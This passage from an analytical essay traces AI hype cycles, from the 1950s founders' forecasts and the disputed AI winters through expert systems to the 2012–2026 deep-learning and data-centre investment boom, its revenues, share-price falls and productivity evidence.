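This makes the curve attractive to people whose technology is doing badly. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, describes how supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain used it to present failure as a temporary dip before inevitable success. He objects that the trough is the worst time to make this argument, because there is no evidence yet that the technology will recover. By 2018, Gartner's guide had a label for innovations that would become obsolete before the plateau, and Gartner has since said that some technologies never leave the trough.

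Howard Fosdick, whose 1992 article preceded the hype cycle, proposed a better test. He wrote that a technology past the hype would have some users who could say from experience that it worked for them. Supporters of a technology in the trough can meet this test by naming customers who already depend on it.

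## How hopes for AI rose and fell, 1956 to 2012

Because most technologies do not follow the hype cycle, critics who expect another AI winter have to rely on the history of AI. Most accounts describe two booms, each followed by a winter, and date the winters to about 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. The first winter hurt a few famous laboratories, but the number of people interested in AI grew quickly throughout. The second hit the whole field in the United States and Britain.

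### The first promises

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave AI its name and requested funding for ten men to study the subject for two months. They conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a "significant advance" in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, and the group met at Dartmouth College in 1956.

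The first AI programs were impressive for their time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote one that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a standard work on logic. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. The agency added about $3 million a year until the 1970s, with few conditions.

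The founders' forecasts were bolder than their results. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes several of these:

| Year | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Happened in 1997 |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1968 | Arguably happened in 1996, in algebra |
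| 1961 | Claude Shannon: laboratories will produce something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971–76 | Missed |
| 1965 | Simon: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky: the problem of creating AI will be largely solved "within a generation" | 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life*: a machine will have average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Missed |

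Histories usually date Simon's promise about "any work" to 1965, but Mitchell dates it to 1960. Simon held a similar view by then. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

The most extreme forecast in the table is also the least reliably attributed. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself and reach genius level within months, much as in Good's intelligence explosion. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach was certainly careless. He called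 Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought the robot was having the same thoughts as he was. But Minsky was also known for exaggerating. Horgan recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that one of Minsky's associates warned him before a visit in 1993 about quoting Minsky's more outrageous remarks.

The exact words matter less because Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many found it somewhat wishful and said it would take 15 years, but that forecast failed too. Fifteen years is also at the low end of the range that Armstrong and Sotala later found most popular among forecasters of human-level AI.

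Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old forecasts to their original sources for Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known forecasts show. Some statements by the field's founders were quite cautious. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Minsky wrote in 1961 that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and might dominate it. He gave no date, and few people would now dispute that prediction.

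### Perceptrons, translation and the Lighthill report

Early AI had two rival methods. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples. His machine had 512 adjustable weights, eight outputs and a 400-pixel camera. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected such a computer to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

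In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book on what a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot learn. The simplest example is "one or the other, but not both". Suppose the machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than a threshold θ. It then has to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs are 0 and the machine stays off, so θ ≥ 0.
- Only the first input is 1 and the machine switches on, so w1 > θ.
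- Only the second input is 1 and the machine switches on, so w2 > θ.
- Both inputs are 1 and the machine stays off, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit in that layer can detect whether at least one input is on, and another can detect whether both are. The output can then turn on when the first unit is active and the second is not. But AI researchers did not yet have a good way to train the extra layer. Funding for neural networks nearly disappeared for about ten years, and people often blame the book. The book cannot be the only cause, because a neural-network project at the Stanford Research Institute had already run out of money in 1966.

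Machine translation lost its American funding the same year. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to investigate its progress. The panel found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. By then the government had spent about $20 million on the research.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed combining them into a general science of machine intelligence. He found that discoveries in every part of AI had fallen short of the impact researchers had promised. Most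 British universities then lost their government support for AI research.

One of Lighthill's main technical arguments was that many AI programs looked for a solution by trying out sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A program with ten choices at each step has ten billion ways to take ten steps. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further ahead in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, each extra step takes almost seven years of progress. Exponential growth in hardware therefore brought only slow, steady gains for this kind of program.

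*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional account of how the ALPAC and Lighthill reports brought about the first AI winter, but it wrongly says that both were mainly about neural networks. ALPAC dealt with translation, and Lighthill mostly with robots and general-purpose programs.

American funding also changed for a reason largely unrelated to AI's results. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much power over university research. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for work not directly related to military needs. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and began to demand more specific results. The laboratories had partly invited such demands, since MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* lists practical systems for controlling machines by sight and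 understanding written language among its immediate goals.

### Was there a first winter?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter is largely a later invention, spread more through online summaries than through scholarly history. He looked for signs that the field had shrunk and instead found growth. SIGART was the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Its membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew by about 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

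The other evidence supports the same conclusion. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s. Growth in its use paused only in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

Haigh attributes the AI winter's reputation to the people who described it. Cuts in military funding fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. People at less famous universities had less to lose because they had never received that kind of money.

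His figures measure interest rather than funding. Joining a society is cheap, and many students may choose a subject even while its grants are shrinking. He also accepts that British support fell and that some American laboratories suffered, though he is unsure how much Lighthill influenced anyone outside Britain. If an AI winter is a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s only partly qualify. This considerably weakens the hype-cycle view, because its claim that AI repeatedly collapses then rests on one clear case, in the late 1980s.

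### Expert systems

The second boom began with expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the rules the specialist followed, ran them on test cases and took the mistakes back to the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the main promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote for the computer manufacturer DEC. Customers ordered DEC's computers in parts, and somebody had to check that the parts would work together. In a simplified example, an order includes three disk drives, but each controller can run only two. One of XCON's rules adds a second controller, and another assigns it a slot in the cabinet. If no slot is free, a further rule adds a second cabinet, which triggers the rules for power supplies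 and cables. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Rules like these are expensive to keep up to date because, as Kurzweil later pointed out, they interfere with one another. A new disk drive that needs more power can make an old rule about power supplies wrong, and someone then has to find the other rules that depend on it. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

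If each of them cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million a year, so on DEC's own figures the systems were still very profitable. Toosi and colleagues describe a much smaller benefit, $40 million over nearly four years, which would have left a smaller profit. But maintenance costs depend on how complicated a company's products are, while savings depend on how many it sells, so a company with equally complicated products and a tenth of DEC's sales would have spent $6 million to save $4 million.

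Governments joined in because they were afraid of falling behind. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers that cost more than $1.3 billion. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles. He wrote a book on the subject with Pamela McCorduck, and its reviewer in The New York Review of Books expected good Japanese hardware but thought full success very unlikely if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

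Feigenbaum's campaign still worked, and in 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. An American industrial consortium supported Cyc, the researcher Doug Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules but is still far from general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

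### The warning and the collapse

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) introduced a conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". Demand for AI workers was so frantic that a few months' experience was enough to get a well-paid job. McDermott feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster, and he described a worst case for the next five years. Some colleagues called this scenario the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war.

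| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards fast numerical computing |
| Japan's project goes nowhere and the government leaves computing | The project missed its original goals, but Japan did not leave computing |
| Every start-up fails | Many failed, but not all |
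| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but universities kept their AI courses and staff |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to mention AI in job applications |

Haigh writes that the disaster took place just as McDermott had described. That is slightly too strong, but McDermott's scenario, which he called unlikely, was closer to what happened than any of the founders' forecasts.

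The manufacturers of Lisp machines were among the first to fail. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI, and these expensive workstations had processors designed to run it quickly. Companies had built perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988, but the market had already collapsed in 1987 because ordinary computers could do the same work for much less money. The steady improvement of cheap computers, an example of Kurzweil's accelerating returns, therefore contributed to the AI winter by ruining companies that sold AI hardware.

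Haigh attributes the collapse of expert systems to the work of maintaining them. Companies that had bought them to depend less on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules, when AI specialists were scarce and expensive. This explanation fits better than IEEE Spectrum's, which is again that the systems needed special hardware. That explains the failure of the machines better than that of the software. If hardware had been the only problem, companies could have moved their expert systems to cheap desktop computers and used more of them than before.

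### Why the promises failed

Hype explains why the disappointment with AI was so great, but not why AI disappointed people. McDermott blamed excessive expectations before the disappointment came, and many histories agree with him, but exaggeration was common in computing, and other parts of the field survived it. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started from bold, disputed ideas and produced impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Databases became a huge industry, with Oracle as its best-known company. Early forecasts about computer graphics and scientific computing were also too optimistic, but engineers eventually surpassed them.

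The computer scientist James Hendler, who warned in 2008 that another winter might be coming, blamed funders' cuts to basic research in the 1970s for leaving expert systems without new ideas ten years later. In his view, companies developed the existing methods as far as they could, but no new research was ready to overcome their weaknesses. His explanation is plausible for the elite laboratories, which had produced most of the leading ideas. It fits less well with the rapid growth that Haigh found in the rest of the field, and Cyc's long struggle suggests that more money for the same methods would not have been enough.

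Kurzweil and Moravec blame the hardware. Moravec argued in the 1990s that the computers running AI programs had stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper in those decades, but laboratories used the savings to buy machines for more researchers rather than to buy faster machines. On Kurzweil's 2001 curve, $1 million bought about 1.4 million calculations per second in 1970 and a billion in 1985. Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain is 10^15. The computers were therefore too slow by a factor of about 700 million in the first boom and a million in the second. They also had too little memory. The robot in Darrach's article had 7 million bits, and he cites an estimate of a trillion for the brain.

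McCarthy and colleagues had argued earlier that computers might be too small and slow for some of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Both explanations are partly right, because they apply to different methods. Neural networks and statistical programs needed more computing power and improved greatly when they got it. Rule-based systems were held back by the work of writing and updating their rules. With a computer a million times as fast, DEC's staff would still have had to work out which rules to change when a new disk drive came out.

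Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, looks for the cause in how people think about intelligence. She describes four fallacies:

- People see success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to calling the first monkey that climbed a tree a step towards landing on the moon.
- People assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines. In fact, chess turned out to be much easier to program than walking through a crowd.
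- Researchers give programs flattering names. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may mislead himself, and suggested calling it "G0034" until it had proved itself.
- People assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

The first two explain the founders' mistakes well. Simon and Newell saw a program prove theorems, which is hard for people, and concluded that programs would soon do everything else. Expert systems failed in a similar way, because the specialists relied on common sense without noticing it and so never mentioned it to the knowledge engineers.

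Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue, but her fallacies are a poor guide to which narrow successes will lead further. In the 1990s, a neural network that read handwritten digits looked as narrow as a chess program, yet it belonged to the family of methods that has dominated AI since 2012. The fallacies would have been as good a reason to expect failure from the digit reader as from XCON.

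None of the four explanations is complete. Researchers could not keep their promises because some methods did not scale and computers were too slow for others that might have. These problems do not explain when the money disappeared, since search programs were no worse in 1974 than in 1970 and expert systems did not get worse in 1987. The timing depended on a law about military research, one British council's doubts about a laboratory, Reagan-era budget cuts and the price of desktop computers.

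### How deep was the second winter?

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured interest in AI through New York Times coverage. They collected more than three million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and picked out the paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, just over 8,000 in total. Three paid workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked specific hopes and fears.

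Coverage of AI fell from about 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, as the industry was shrinking. Such complaints became slightly more common again in recent years, but many of the articles were about earlier disappointments.

Throughout the thirty years, however, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. During the AI winter, the newspaper mostly lost interest in AI. This does not fit Gartner's description of the trough, in which the press turns negative.

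Fast and Horvitz's data cannot show whether there was a first AI winter or how the second boom began. For 1956 to 1986, they had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 of those mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977. The second boom was already well under way when their full data start.

Other measures confirm the second winter but disagree about when it ended:

| Measure | Peak | Low point |
|---|---|---|
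| Share of New York Times articles that mention AI | Before the fall that began in 1987 | 1995 |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 |
| "Artificial intelligence" in English-language books | Late 1980s | Still falling in 2010 |

By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak, although newspaper coverage had already begun to rise. Books may have lagged because authors take longer than journalists to respond to a new fashion. From 1995 to 2010, no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The winter was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

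### What grew during the winter

AI became more useful while it was out of fashion, though often under other names. Companies kept writing rule-based programs but called them "business logic". The most important progress came from methods that learned from data, as Haigh describes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM).

Speech recognition is the clearest case. Researchers had assumed that a machine must understand language to transcribe it. In the 1970s, a group at IBM instead had its program learn how likely one word is to follow another. The group needed a lot of text, and found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the program could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, personal computers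 could transcribe continuous speech as people talked. The hardware explanation works very well here, because faster machines turned a laboratory method into a product.

Neural networks took longer to become popular. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training networks with several layers, which removed the limitation that Minsky and Papert had described. The method works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Ten years later, banks were using such networks to read the amounts on cheques. In 1987 researchers founded a conference on neural networks, which later grew much larger than the main American AI meeting. Most of these researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" until after 2012, when a neural network easily won a major image-recognition contest.

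Kurzweil complained in 2005 that many observers thought AI had never recovered from the AI winter. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, he pointed to many thousands of AI applications that were already part of the infrastructure of every industry. He said AI had advanced solidly for a decade and a half, a period that covers most of the years others count as winter. The history supports this claim, because the methods were improving even as people lost interest. It doesn't show that progress was exponential, since nobody has a single measure of what AI could do in those years.

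Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when attendance at AI conferences was at its low point, according to Haigh. Simon and Minsky had made their forecasts while AI was attracting heavy funding and their own programs were drawing attention. Kurzweil predicted human-level machines when few people in computing wanted to be associated with the idea, so excitement about AI cannot explain the date he predicted.

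Excitement about computing in general may have influenced Kurzweil more than excitement about AI did. Shares in internet and computer companies were booming, and the Nasdaq more than doubled between the end of 1998 and its peak in March 2000. He fitted his curve at the end of a period when hardware was improving unusually fast, and shortly before the crash he also predicted ten years of economic expansion.

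## Hopes, money and adoption since 2012

The AI boom since 2012 has followed the hype cycle only in part. Expectations rose steeply with deep learning and again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have fallen back more than once, but spending and use kept growing each time. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 is the first sign that spending might fall too.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

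Once neural networks could recognise images, machines seemed likely to soon do any job that depends on sight. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. Programs read many scans well, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

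Driverless cars cost investors much more. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year. Gartner placed driverless cars at the peak of its main chart in 2015. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen shut theirs down in 2022, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept going, and by the end of 2025 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) put autonomous vehicles on the slope of enlightenment because their use had grown in some places, even though some companies had lost their operating licences.

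Few AI technologies fit the curve this well. While driverless cars were in their trough, investors were already putting large sums into language models, so one failed promise did not cause an AI winter.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. It asked some when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

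| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for the two should be almost the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Most respondents probably had no settled view, and the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers, so neither date is very reliable.

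The changes between surveys are more informative because the questions stayed the same. The date by which researchers expected machines to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released. Hype could cause such a jump, but so could a sensible response to surprising evidence. The researchers in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027. Kurzweil's date of 2029 must have seemed early to them but not absurd, especially as his prediction requires machines to do less than every task.

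Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts, uses another definition in its best-known question on AGI. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on exams and programming problems. In 2020, the median forecast was about fifty years away. It was 2031 at the start of 2025 and about 2033 by the end of 2025.

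Doubts had grown after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman compared using it to talking with someone who has a doctorate in any subject, but many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had. Within two weeks AI shares had dropped, newspapers were reporting that 95% of companies got nothing from generative AI, and Altman had told journalists that investors were overexcited. Yet METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, found that GPT-5 was roughly on trend, though people had hoped for more than the trend implied. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes.

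Some of the boldest forecasters also became more cautious. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027. In November 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and put his own estimate at around 2030. All these figures show how expectations changed in response to ChatGPT and GPT-5, but they are a poor guide to what the same people think now because they predate the AI progress of 2026.

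### Where Gartner puts AI

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in August 2023 and past the peak in June 2024. The 2024 chart also placed AGI more than ten years from mainstream adoption. That is at least five years later than Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, although adoption would come later than invention.

BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI was in the trough by the following summer. Companies had spent an average of $1.9 million on it in 2024, but few chief executives were satisfied with the results. Excitement had moved to AI agents, which Gartner (2025) placed at the peak. A year later, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still placed them there.

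News reports can make these placements sound more dramatic than they are. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reported that AI had "hit rock bottom" on the chart, but Gartner was describing cloud AI services, one entry among dozens. Gartner had moved them backwards, as it once did with machine learning, because so many new generative products had come on the market.

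Gartner's statements for 2026 are hard to reduce to one position. In January, Gartner (2026) said that AI would be in the trough throughout the year. In May, Digital Today reporter Chi-gyu Hwang wrote that none of the 30 technologies on the generative AI chart had reached the plateau. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, Gartner called large language models the most mature generative AI technology and expected assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau soon. In its general AI chart, published in October, Gartner (2026) found that companies now worried less about what the models could do than about reliability, cost and control.

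This trough is strange, because Gartner describes a trough as a time when suppliers merge or close. In January 2026 Gartner instead forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion, and in May Gartner (2026) raised the figure to $2.59 trillion. The May forecast partly explains this. Suppliers were doing most of the spending, largely on data centres, while their business customers held back. The customers may well have been in a trough while suppliers kept spending as if at a peak.

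Gartner has also made testable predictions about failure. In 2024 it expected companies to abandon at least 30% of their generative AI projects after a first trial by the end of 2025. A 2025 survey by S&P Global found that the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before putting them to use, so Gartner's forecast was, if anything, conservative. Gartner now expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, and at least half of generative AI projects to exceed their budgets through 2028. Companies have always abandoned many software projects and overspent on others, so without a comparison these numbers are weak evidence about whether there is a bubble.

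### The size of the boom

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres for AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026.

The boom of the 1980s was tiny by comparison. The five companies now spend the equivalent of the Strategic Computing Initiative's ten-year budget, roughly $3 billion in today's money, in about a day and a half. A collapse in the 1980s could ruin laboratories and start-ups without affecting the American economy.

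The internet boom is a closer match. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compares spending by the largest data-centre companies with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, which ended in a collapse and a mild recession. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, uses a broader measure, which covers all American data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. He estimates this at about $840 billion a year.

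| Investment | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom networks, 2000 | 1.2% | Slok |
| Largest data-centre companies, 2025 | 1.4% | Slok |
| Data centres and equipment, late 2026 | about 2.5% | Furman |
| Largest data-centre companies, forecast for 2027–2029 | about 3% | Slok |
| AI buildout, projected average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% | Slok |

In September 2025 Semafor argued that the source of the money matters more than the amount. Railway and telecom companies had borrowed heavily, and their lenders failed with them. When Semafor wrote, the big technology companies could still pay for their data centres out of what their businesses earned. That is changing. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that their capital spending in 2026 is on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They also increasingly rent data centres from separate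 companies that borrow to build them. This keeps the technology companies' reported debt low, but the lenders still depend on a few tenants and on demand for AI that may not appear.

The assets also age faster than rails or cables. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which loses its value sooner the faster computing improves. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a chip bought five years from now will do almost eight times as much work for the same money as one bought today. People used the cables left by the telecom bust for decades. An AI bust would leave buildings and power connections, but the machines inside would quickly become outdated.

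### Revenue and share prices

The companies that sell AI models are growing very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full.

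In January, Gartner forecast that the world would spend $26 billion on AI models in 2026. The two companies took in slightly more than that in one quarter. Gartner may count some of this money as software, but it still seems to have badly underestimated demand in a year it assigned to the trough.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both losing money, and their growth had slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November.

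In October Gartner (2026) estimated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investments and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It warned that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending could be exposed to impairment, meaning that owners may have to record their assets as worth less than they paid.

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $108 billion in the third quarter. If they earned that much in the first of five years, their revenue would have to grow more than 2.6-fold every year to total $8.5 trillion, and would exceed $5 trillion in the fifth year. Data centres have other customers too, so the two companies would need less revenue than this. Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold in the past year, but few companies this large have sustained anything close to that pace.

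Investors began to doubt that AI investments would pay off. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and the Nasdaq fell again on 4 December.

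This decline is still small compared with the internet crash, in which the Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Furman writes that seven companies tied to the AI buildout had more than tripled in value since the launch of ChatGPT, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Even if they lost a quarter of their value, they would be worth more than twice as much as in 2022. But the first weeks of a crash look much like an ordinary correction, so it is too early to tell from the decline which one this is.

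### How companies use AI

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely with the question asked. A little under a fifth of American companies told the Census Bureau around the end of 2025 that they had used it in the previous two weeks. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% said their firms used AI. More than 80% of the firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

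Later surveys found a similar pattern. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call adoption widespread but shallow. Executives at ordinary American firms reported gains, which seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs, and expected larger ones. Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully extended AI across several business units or put it first in how they work. In its survey on agents, 17% had deployed them, and more than 60% expected to within two years.

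Baslandze and colleagues also found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. A METR experiment in early 2025 shows how large such a gap can be. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools are now old. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers did not want to do any tasks without AI. This made the results hard to interpret, but suggests the tools had become more useful to them.

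### Do 95% of pilots fail?

The most widely quoted figure about company pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA released in summer 2025. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. The companies were not a random sample, and the results rest largely on interviews rather than company accounts.

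The headline is also inaccurate. For AI tools designed for a particular task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The success rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 25%. Most of the other 95% of organisations had never run a pilot. For general tools such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put them into use, which is four out of five of those that ran a pilot.

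Challapally and colleagues looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which is early for anything that requires a company to reorganise. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended tools that can learn and remember, which agents are supposed to do. The report's finding that specialised tools often stall is plausible and agrees with other surveys, but the 95% figure is not the failure rate of pilots.

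### Effects on the economy

Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He put the extra investment into a large economic model that the Federal Reserve uses. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this went on imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to American output, leaving about 0.3% of GDP. Rising share prices also made people richer and encouraged them to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

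These are effects of building AI and of owning shares in it. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using it, and calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

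Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 because companies had begun to benefit from earlier investments. He calls this pattern, in which productivity falls before it rises, a J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, also uses the J-curve to explain the weak figures so far. Suppose ten employees produce 100 units a year, and two of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 80, or eight units per employee. If all ten then produce 120 units a year, productivity rises to twelve.

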